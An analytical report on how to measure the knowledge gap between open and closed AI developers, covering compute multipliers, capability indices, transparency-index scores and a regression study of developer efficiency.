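# Measuring the Knowledge Gap Between Open Training Recipes and Closed Frontier Models

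## What the knowledge gap is and what units it is measured in

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest language models and publish little about how they make them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, let anyone download their models, and a few research groups also publish the data and code behind theirs. The downloadable models trail the best closed ones by some months. Part of that lead comes from spending. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI. Another part, called the knowledge gap, may come from methods and working experience that the closed laboratories have and open developers lack. The size of this gap matters for policy because limits on chip exports restrict computing power but do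 not stop a method from leaking or a rival from working it out independently.

### How developers build a model, and how much they release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development as a series of stages. Developers first collect text and other data, filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of fragments of text, called tokens, and learns to predict what comes next. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the resulting base model usable by fine-tuning it on worked examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs such as a correct answer to a maths problem. They evaluate the model between rounds and continue until it meets their specification.

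*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such pipeline from end to end. The larger of its models has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more from a mix rich in code, maths and question answering, and then on long documents before starting post-training. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and 47 of those days went to the stages up to the base model. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run costs 2.75 million dollars. That covers running the finished recipe but leaves out most of the research that went into finding it, which is where the know-how comes from.

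Openness comes in degrees, and developers have no single agreed definition of it, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download; *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Most models that people call "open source" are open-weight models released without their training data or the code that produced them. Many open-weight developers also publish a technical report, though these reports can give little detail on the points a rival would want to know. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the pretraining documentation of 27 open-weight releases. Developers gave the size of the training corpus for 23 of the releases, but none released the training code or described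 the mix of domains fully enough to earn credit in the audit.

A fully open recipe includes the weights, the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Olmo 3 and the more recent release documented in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) both meet that standard.

### The gap as a counterfactual

The knowledge gap is how far an open developer's model would fall short of a closed laboratory's model if the open developer had the laboratory's computing power, data and other resources for one training run, but only the knowledge that open developers have today. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can run this experiment, so every published estimate is a substitute for it.

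It helps to write a model's performance as a function of four inputs:

$$P = f(C, K, D, T)$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $K$ is know-how, $D$ is data, and $T$ is access to a teacher model, a stronger model whose outputs a developer can train on (a practice called distillation). With the subscript $c$ for the closed laboratory and $o$ for the open developer, the knowledge gap is

$$G = f(C_c, K_c, D_c, T_c) - f(C_c, K_o, D_c, T_c)$$

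Only $K$ changes between the two terms. On a public leaderboard, all four inputs differ at once, and some may widen the measured gap while others narrow it. The closed laboratory's extra compute makes its lead in knowledge look larger than it is. Teacher access can make that lead look smaller, because an open developer that trains on a closed model's outputs gets some of the results without learning the methods behind them.

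Even careful decompositions do not isolate $K$. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split the performance of 809 models into the effects of scale, progress shared across the field, the developer, and the individual model. They call the developer effect "secret sauce" and say it may include fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence, so it combines $K$, $D$ and $T$ in the notation above.

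The definition specifies extra compute "for one training run" so that only the final run gets larger and knowledge stays fixed at a date. Laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, as Epoch AI points out, and an open developer with a closed laboratory's entire research budget would presumably find many of the missing methods within a year or two. That would close the gap the thought experiment is meant to measure.

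### Undisclosed, unknown and valuable

A method belongs in the knowledge gap only if open developers lack it and it would improve their models. People often confuse these two conditions with each other and with whether closed laboratories have disclosed the method. Disclosure is a poor guide to either condition. Open developers can be unable to use a published method because it takes practice that nobody wrote down, and they may already know a method that laboratories still keep secret.

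OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows that an unpublished method can stop counting toward the knowledge gap. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 with little information about how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering. Within months several other laboratories had reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute, according to Epoch AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. An auditor would still mark OpenAI down for not publishing its method. But once open developers had an equivalent, the basic technique added nothing to the gap, although later refinements of it might. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes a cycle in which a frontier laboratory jumps ahead with a new idea and others reverse-engineer it. If that is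 right, an estimate of the gap needs a date, and one made just after a breakthrough will be larger than one made a year later.

Other secrets are worthless to a competitor. One criterion in Islam and Zaman's audit covers who provided the computing hardware. Knowing this would not raise anyone's benchmark scores, so it adds nothing to the gap, however long a company withholds it. A laboratory may also guard a training trick that does nothing, because no one there has tried removing it. Outsiders cannot distinguish such a trick from a valuable one.

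A private dataset is harder to classify because only part of its value is method, such as knowing which pages to discard, how much code to mix with prose, and how to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The rest is property, such as licensed archives, records of user conversations and the work of paid annotators. A workable test is whether a full written description would let an open developer with the same budget build an equivalent dataset. If so, the advantage is knowledge and belongs to $K$. If the developer would still need the licences or the users, it belongs to $D$.

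The measured gap can be much larger if data is counted as knowledge rather than as a resource. Another essay from Epoch AI tentatively argues that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains that researchers have credited to better algorithms, and puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

Open-weight developers also withhold information about their models. In Islam and Zaman's audit, DeepSeek's early releases met six of 24 disclosure criteria and its V4-Flash model met three. DeepSeek knows its own data mix, so a closed laboratory with an equally good mix has no advantage over DeepSeek there, but it does have one over a university group that works from published recipes. The gap can therefore be measured from two baselines: what the best open-weight developer knows, including what it keeps secret, and what anyone can read. The gap should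 be wider from the public baseline, since DeepSeek can read everything the university group can. Comparisons between open-weight and closed models use the first baseline, while attempts to rebuild a model from a published recipe use the second.

### Points, multipliers and months

Checklist points count what a release discloses. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, while 14 releases with reproducible recipes averaged 16.07. The difference is partly a result of how they defined the two groups. Every criterion carries the same weight, so a release earns as much for naming its hardware provider as for describing its data mix. The score shows how much is undisclosed, but not whether anyone lacks that information or would gain from it.

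A compute multiplier measures how much training compute a method saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its multiplier is 2. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Mertens and colleagues estimate it with a standard rule, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, this gives about $10^{24}$ FLOP.

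In Amodei's illustrative example, a model that costs 1 million dollars to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a 10-million-dollar model solves 40%, and a 100-million-dollar model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. With a 2× method, the developer can reach 40% for 5 million dollars, or keep spending 10 million and get the model that would otherwise have cost 20 million. On this curve, that model solves $40 + 20 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 46%, of the tasks. The 20 million is the developer's *effective* compute, which is actual compute times the multiplier (measured here in dollars instead of FLOP). The multipliers of separate methods can be multiplied together as long as the methods do not overlap. Amodei says that frontier companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2×, and four of those together make roughly 2×.

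In this unit the knowledge gap is the number $m$ that satisfies

$$f(mC_c, K_o, D_c, T_c) = f(C_c, K_c, D_c, T_c)$$

An $m$ of 3 would mean that the open developer needs three times the closed laboratory's compute to make up for what it does not know. Researchers use the same unit for software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. But software progress is a change over time, and it can be fast even when every developer knows the same things.

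A multiplier can also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3× at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26× at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Both amounts of compute are tiny by current standards, so a multiplier from a small experiment may be far off for a frontier model. A figure for $m$ should come with the amount of compute at which it holds.

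Benchmark points are the most familiar unit, but a single benchmark is useful only for a while, because strong models soon score close to 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing earns zero. It then looks for a capability $\theta_m$ for each model, and a difficulty $\delta_b$ and slope $a_b$ for each benchmark, that together best reproduce the known results through the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

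$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(\theta_m - \delta_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* states that only differences between models are meaningful.

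The effect of an 8-point difference on benchmark scores depends on the benchmark's slope. Where one model scores 50%, the formula predicts that a model 8 points lower will score about 35% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 16% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The index also reduces all ability to one number, so it will only slightly reflect know-how that a laboratory has concentrated in one field. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

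The replication lag is the time, measured in months, between a closed model reaching some level and an open model reaching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by field, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

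The gap between two models can look different depending on the unit. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 are close in points, scoring 148.2 and 150 on the ECI, a difference well inside the margin of error. Kimi is behind in time, because it came out nearly six months later. But it is well ahead per unit of compute, because GPT-5 used more than ten times as much in training, on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, had those extra months of other people's research to draw on, and Anthropic has accused it of training on Claude's outputs, so $T$ could explain as much of Kimi's apparent efficiency as $K$ does.

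## Transparency checklists: what developers leave unsaid

The best-known measure of what AI companies withhold is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group of academic researchers has published three times since October 2023. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, including language models.) Each company is assessed on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about one flagship model, and its score is the number of indicators it satisfies. A low score is not evidence that a company is withholding valuable methods, although some of the scores help to show where undisclosed methods could be.

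### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and compute. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover usage, policies and accountability.

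The team contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team also scored six companies that did not submit a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, using reports it compiled from their official publications. Two team members scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the others by discussion. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

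The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of the difference comes from information that the seven had never published before, and some probably reflects how willing each company is to disclose anything.

The criteria for earning a point are precise, but they often have little to do with what a rival would want to know. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the criteria and a model answer for each indicator. To earn the point for training compute, a company must state the number of operations to one significant figure. DeepSeek had published the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours it took to train V3, the base for its R1 model. Outsiders can estimate the operations from that figure, but DeepSeek got no point. It did get one for disclosing its stages of development, for which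 the model answer is a single sentence naming five stages. It earned two more for describing how it filtered personal information, hate speech, pornography and spam out of its data, though that description would be little help to anyone trying to choose better training text.

A company can earn the point on a few indicators even by stating that it does not know the answer. One of these indicators covers the pay, location and protection of its data workers.

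### Three editions, three different measurements

The index's average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score any company has received. At the low end, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

These averages are a poor guide to how company behaviour changed. In 2023 the team worked only from public information. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and they released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of that year's rise. For 2025 the team revised the indicators and made several of them stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones, and nine are unchanged.

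The set of companies also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The average for the whole index fell by 17 points, but the changes that Wan and colleagues report for the nine companies in both editions imply that their average fell by only five or six. Most of the overall drop therefore comes from the change in which companies were included. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5. The drop among the nine is hard to interpret, because the questions were harder in 2025 and Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports. Participation fell from 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

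Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta had previously disclosed how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Citations to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refer to the same paper, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later published.

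### The indicators that concern training

Four blocks of indicators come closest to the knowledge needed to train a model. They cover data acquisition (12 indicators), data properties such as size and mix (5), compute (9), and model information such as architecture and parent models (4). Wan and colleagues publish the percentage each company earned in each block. Converting those percentages to points and adding them up gives each company a training sub-score out of 30.

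| Company | Flagship weights | Full index (100) | Data acquisition (12) | Data properties (5) | Compute (9) | Model information (4) | Training sub-score (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 30 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
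| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank fourth and seventh on the full index, just above DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but fall below all three on the training sub-score. There, DeepSeek and Meta share fourth place, Alibaba is sixth, Anthropic is eighth and OpenAI ties for tenth. Anthropic and OpenAI score higher overall because of indicators such as those on risk evaluation, usage policies and incident reporting. The five open-weight developers average 14.6 of the 30 training points, while the eight closed ones average 4.4, or 2 without Writer.

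Differences in participation do not explain DeepSeek's lead over OpenAI. OpenAI wrote its own report and DeepSeek did not, which should have favoured OpenAI.

Outsiders also learn very little from the few points that closed laboratories earned. OpenAI earned its single point, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. Google, Amazon and xAI each earned one compute point for disclosing that they use their own computing clusters. Eight of the 30 indicators have no direct bearing on how to train a better model. They cover crawler opt-outs, notice to users, payment for licensed data, the treatment of data workers, the compute provider, and energy, carbon and water. Without those eight, DeepSeek keeps 9 of 22 points, and OpenAI and xAI have none.

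Post-training gets very little attention. Three indicators outside the four blocks relate to it: the stages of development, the objective of each stage, and the capabilities the developer optimised for. DeepSeek satisfies all three. But a company can satisfy them with short lists, and the sample answer for capabilities names coding, factual retrieval, languages other than English and tool use. No indicator covers how a developer builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning or decides what to reward, which a rival would have wanted to know when o1 appeared.

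### From "undisclosed" to "important"

The argument that unpublished methods are valuable is roughly that a laboratory withholds a method because it helps the laboratory build better models, and that open developers do not have this method. The more a laboratory leaves unpublished, then, the more of its performance would come from knowledge that others lack.

Some evidence supports the claim about motive. Google told the index team that figures for training compute, combined with parameter counts and other details, could give competitors an idea of its approach. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with the same sentence, saying it withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Wan and colleagues observe that companies are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. When a company publishes detailed usage policies but not the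 size of its model, the omission is presumably deliberate.

Companies also have reasons other than competition to withhold information. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data, and Anthropic has settled one for 1.5 billion dollars. Google also cited the risk that outsiders could poison its training data and the lack of standard methods for reporting environmental impact. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. Competitive advantage therefore explains silence about compute and architecture better than silence about data, since a laboratory with an ordinary dataset and cautious lawyers would disclose as little as one with a valuable dataset. A laboratory that keeps a method secret for competitive reasons may also be wrong about the method's value.

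The index examines each company separately, so it provides no evidence on whether open developers lack the method. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek discloses the mix of subjects in its pretraining data, and both score zero on that indicator regardless of whose mix is better. DeepSeek left 20 of the 30 training indicators unsatisfied, but when the baseline is the best open-weight developer, whatever DeepSeek knows about those 20 counts as open developers' knowledge. The same applies to what Meta and Alibaba leave undisclosed, so nondisclosure does not measure what open developers lack.

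Adding up the silences creates a further problem, because every indicator carries the same weight, as in Islam and Zaman's audit. Suppose a laboratory withholds a number of methods, and method $i$ has a compute multiplier $m_i$. Let $u_i$ be 1 if open developers lack an equivalent and 0 if they have one. If the methods do not overlap, their combined multiplier $m$ satisfies

$$\log m = \sum_i u_i \log m_i$$

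A transparency score contains no information about $u_i$ or $m_i$, so a checklist would give the same score to two laboratories that each withhold 20 methods, even if their advantages differ widely. If open developers already know 16 of the first laboratory's methods, and the other four save 1.2× each, the size that Amodei describes as common, its advantage is $1.2^4$, or about 2.1×. If open developers know none of the second laboratory's methods, and all 20 save 1.2× each, its advantage is $1.2^{20}$, or about 38×.

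The results are also hard to reconcile with the argument that what developers leave undisclosed must be valuable. Mistral satisfied none of the 30 training indicators, fewer than Anthropic or Google, so by that reasoning its secrets would be worth at least as much as Anthropic's. Yet the index team included Anthropic for its position at the technical frontier and Mistral to represent Europe.

The checklists still support a weaker conclusion, that undisclosed knowledge could lie in the areas where closed laboratories leave indicators unsatisfied. If a closed laboratory has published a method in full, secrecy about that method cannot explain its lead, although skill in applying it still might. But Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI satisfy only 11 of their combined 120 training indicators, so the checklists rule out very little.

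### What the index is for, and how other checklists differ

The index's creators do not claim that it measures training knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes their hope at launch that ranking companies would push them to disclose more and would guide policymakers towards effective regulation. Wan and colleagues give similar purposes, presenting transparency as a way to improve corporate governance, reduce harm to society and promote competition. An indicator on whistleblower protection fits these purposes. Wan and colleagues also attribute most of the variation between companies to how much each prioritizes transparency, since IBM and Midjourney face many of the same pressures but ended up at opposite ends of the upstream scores. If that is right, the scores are a poor measure of how much each company has to hide.

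Other checklists score a release by how much of it people can inspect and reuse. The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes by which components the developer has published, and its top class includes the training data. The European Open Source AI Index grades elements such as weights, data, code and documentation as open, partly open or closed. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, bases its score on both a model's terms of use and how much its developer has published about data and methods.

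These checklists come closer to measuring training knowledge in one respect, because they give credit for releasing the data and code themselves, whereas the transparency index often accepts a description. They also show how little a downloadable model reveals about its recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for. But the checklists also give credit for permissive licences, which determine what users may do with a model and add nothing to what they know about its training. The checklists are also of little use for comparing closed laboratories, since a model without a public release has almost nothing to score.

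Regulation may soon raise transparency scores without telling outsiders much more. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the official template for this summary, and they expect the requirement to increase disclosure. But the template allows very broad answers. In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported the amount of video by ticking a box for 10,000 to 1 million hours.

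### What a checklist of training knowledge would ask

To measure training knowledge, a checklist would first need to require more detail. The table below compares what earns a point today under the criteria in Stanford CRFM's reports with what a developer would need to match the model.

| Subject | Enough for a point in the 2025 index | What a rival developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data mix | Share of each main domain, to one significant figure | The mix at each stage of training, and how results changed when the developer varied it |
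| Data filtering | The type of tool behind each step, such as a text classifier trained on Wikipedia | The tool itself, its settings and the share of text it removes |
| Post-training | Lists of stages, objectives and target capabilities | How the developer made the tasks and rewards, how many it used and in what order |
| Code | Code that can train and run the model, even if it differs from the internal version | The code and settings that produced the model |
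| Experiments | Total compute, including research | What the experiments tested, and which ideas failed |

Failed experiments belong on the list because a rival that knows about them can avoid paying to repeat them. The search for a recipe can be expensive compared with the final run, as IBM's answer to the cost indicator suggests. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost 10 million dollars in total: 4 million for data processing, 2 million for searching for good training settings, 2 million for the final pretraining run, and 2 million for post-training and related experiments. A rival with the finished recipe and the processed data could skip much of that spending.

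A more detailed checklist would still measure only what developers disclose. To measure the knowledge gap, it would also have to record, for each method, whether the best open developers have an equivalent and how much more compute a developer would need without the method. Both answers would need a date, and the compute estimate would also need to state the amount of compute at which it holds. Methods that do the same job would have to be tested together.

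Outsiders cannot answer these questions about a closed laboratory. The laboratory can say how much a method saves only if it has trained comparable models with and without it, and it may not know what its competitors have discovered privately. An auditor with confidential access to both sides could in principle compare their methods and publish one combined multiplier. This would reveal far less than the item-by-item answers Google objects to giving, but it would not capture skills the engineers have never written down.

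## Comparing models at equal training compute

If two developers train models with the same amount of compute in the same month and one model scores much higher, something other than scale must explain the difference. Researchers can therefore use comparisons at equal compute to study the effect of a laboratory's methods, even when the laboratory has disclosed nothing about them. Closely matched pairs are rare, so researchers usually fit a trend through many models and measure how far each one lies above or below it. This distance is the model's capability residual, the part of its score that training compute and release date do not predict.

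Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 at equal training compute. They found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which seems to leave little for secret methods to explain. Their data also give an estimate of OpenAI's compute efficiency relative to DeepSeek's, but it is too imprecise to show which company is more efficient.

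### From scores to compute multipliers

The study measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with scores adjusted for random guessing. A score near 100% can barely rise however much compute a developer adds. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score $y$ into log-odds, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, so that 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. On this scale, performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then fit

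$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the training compute of model $i$. The term $\delta_t$ depends only on which of three periods the model was released in, so it represents progress shared across the field. The term $\nu_j$ is the same for all models from developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder for model $i$. The capability residual is $\nu_j + \varepsilon_i$.

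The estimated slope $\beta_c$ is 0.789, so ten times more compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. This would raise a model from 50% to about 69%.

To express a developer's advantage as a compute multiplier $M$, the calculation asks how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

$$\beta_c \log_{10}(M c_i) = \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \nu_j$$

Since $\log_{10}(Mc_i) = \log_{10} M + \log_{10} c_i$, the compute terms cancel and leave

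$$M = 10^{\nu_j/\beta_c}$$

The same formula applies to the other effects. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, score 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first, October 2022 to September 2023, at equal compute. The formula gives $10^{0.692/0.789}$, or 7.5×, for shared progress.

### How much the study credits to compute

Mertens and colleagues calculate the importance of each factor in two ways. First, they analyze why scores differ across all 809 models. They add compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit (a Shapley decomposition). Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and shared progress over time for about 7%. The other 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%, and the developer's share ranges from 14%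 to 34%, depending on which models are included.

The 80–90% figure comes from the second calculation, which covers only the top-scoring model in each of the first and last periods. Compute's share of the total of the regression's terms is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between those two models. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the change of developer +0.3 and the model-specific term −1.3.

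Compute can account for a large share of progress even when the knowledge gap is large. In the study's data, the top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold steps. Methods worth a 10× compute multiplier would add only one such step, but a laboratory without them would still need ten times the compute to match a rival that had them.

The 5,000-fold growth figure is also probably too high, partly because of where the study starts. Llama 2 70B came out in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, and trails it by about 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 and $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ for GPT-4.5, an 18-fold increase.

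Compute still appears to explain most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Llama 3.1 405B used about 32 times the compute of Llama 3.1 8B and scores 13.5 ECI points higher, a gain of about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 18-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would add 11 points, and the actual difference is 12. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a newsletter essay, makes a similar calculation from eight Llama 3 models and finds GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. These results imply that two years of better methods at OpenAI added almost nothing, which is hard to believe, so the compute figures or the assumed slope may be inaccurate.

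### Differences between developers and within them

Developer effects, which the study measures relative to a group of small developers, vary widely. The largest are about 61× for Nvidia and Microsoft, followed by 23× for the Chinese developer 01.AI. All three release model weights, so "secret sauce" in this study is not exclusive to closed laboratories. The multipliers for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are about 13×, 10× and 9×. Alibaba's Qwen group, Google and Meta are between 5× and 7×, and DeepSeek is last at 2.3×.

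Some of the largest multipliers may reflect how the study counts compute. Among the major developers' models, Nvidia's Minitron 4B passes 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least compute, $10^{21.4}$ FLOP. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that is only about 100 billion training tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the total excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

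Models from the same developer also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems, it is 186 times as efficient. The study calls this remaining variation "model-specific technology", but the variation includes everything the regression omits, such as specialisation, errors in the compute figures and changes in a developer's methods over time.

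A developer's average may be a poor guide to its individual models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.5 came out two months apart, and V3 scored 73.2% while GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%. On the study's slope, that gap corresponds to 7.7 times more compute, but GPT-4.5 used 63 times more by the study's figures. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore about eight times as efficient, although OpenAI has the higher developer effect.

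### OpenAI against DeepSeek

In the full sample, OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805 and DeepSeek's is 0.282. The multiplier between them is

$$10^{(0.805-0.282)/0.789} \approx 4.6$$

Based on the point estimates alone, DeepSeek would have needed 4.6 times OpenAI's compute to reach the same score. But the standard errors are 0.692 for OpenAI and 0.224 for DeepSeek. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.692^2 + 0.224^2}$, or 0.73, which is larger than the difference of 0.52. Even if we treat the slope as exact, the 95% interval runs from DeepSeek being 14 times as efficient as OpenAI to OpenAI being about 300 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

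The two errors may not be independent, because a mistake in the slope would affect both developers. Even if the errors were perfectly correlated, which would reduce the standard error to its minimum of 0.47, the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and researchers usually require about two.

OpenAI's effect is hard to estimate precisely because its models are much larger than those of the small developers in the comparison group. Predicting what a small developer would have achieved with OpenAI's compute requires extending the regression line a long way, so a slight error in the slope becomes a large error in OpenAI's effect. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are imprecise for the same reason. None of the three companies is statistically distinguishable even from the small developers.

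The multipliers also change when the regression includes different models. The table below applies the formula to the coefficients Mertens and colleagues publish for three samples. A multiplier above 1 means the closed laboratory has the advantage.

| Comparison | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | The 61 of those with the most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI against DeepSeek | 4.6× | 1.9× | 4.2× |
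| OpenAI against Qwen | 1.5× | 0.8× | 24× |
| OpenAI against Meta | 2.2× | 1.8× | 31× |
| Anthropic against DeepSeek | 3.8× | 1.7× | 2.4× |

The 24× ratio between OpenAI and Qwen comes from effects of 2.726 and 2.080 and a slope of 0.467. Much of its size is due to the low slope. At the full sample's slope, the same difference in log-odds would give 6.6×. If the errors are independent, the difference is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual significance threshold. Correlation between the errors could put it on either side of that threshold.

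The last column covers large models, which matter most for the knowledge gap, but it is based on only 61 models and one of its results is implausible. Every developer with a listed effect is estimated to be at least 20,000 times as efficient as the omitted one, which appears to be Nvidia, the leader in the full sample. One or two unusual models could produce this result.

### Guessing the compute of closed models

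Closed laboratories rarely publish the parameter and token counts that the study's compute formula needs. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from *Models Table*, a spreadsheet on the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that these are very uncertain. As long as the slope stays the same, an error in compute throws off the multiplier by the same factor. For example, a model that used a tenth of the compute that the study assumes is ten times as efficient as it looks.

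The study's figure for GPT-4.5, $10^{27.6}$ or about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, is ten times Epoch AI's and hard to reconcile with the hardware. Epoch AI's likely ranges for the training run go up to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 165 days. Each chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so that cluster could have done at most $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ operations in that time. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of the theoretical maximum, which would put the total at no more than about $7 \times 10^{26}$.

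Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models to check whether the guesses affected their conclusions, and compute was still the main driver at the frontier. This supports the general trend, but because the check leaves out the large closed models, it cannot show whether the multiplier between OpenAI and DeepSeek is right.

Without those models, DeepSeek-V3 performs best, and its training compute is also in doubt. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. Epoch AI counts only the parameters in that part and estimates $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The study uses $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 19 times more, which matches the estimate from counting all of V3's parameters.

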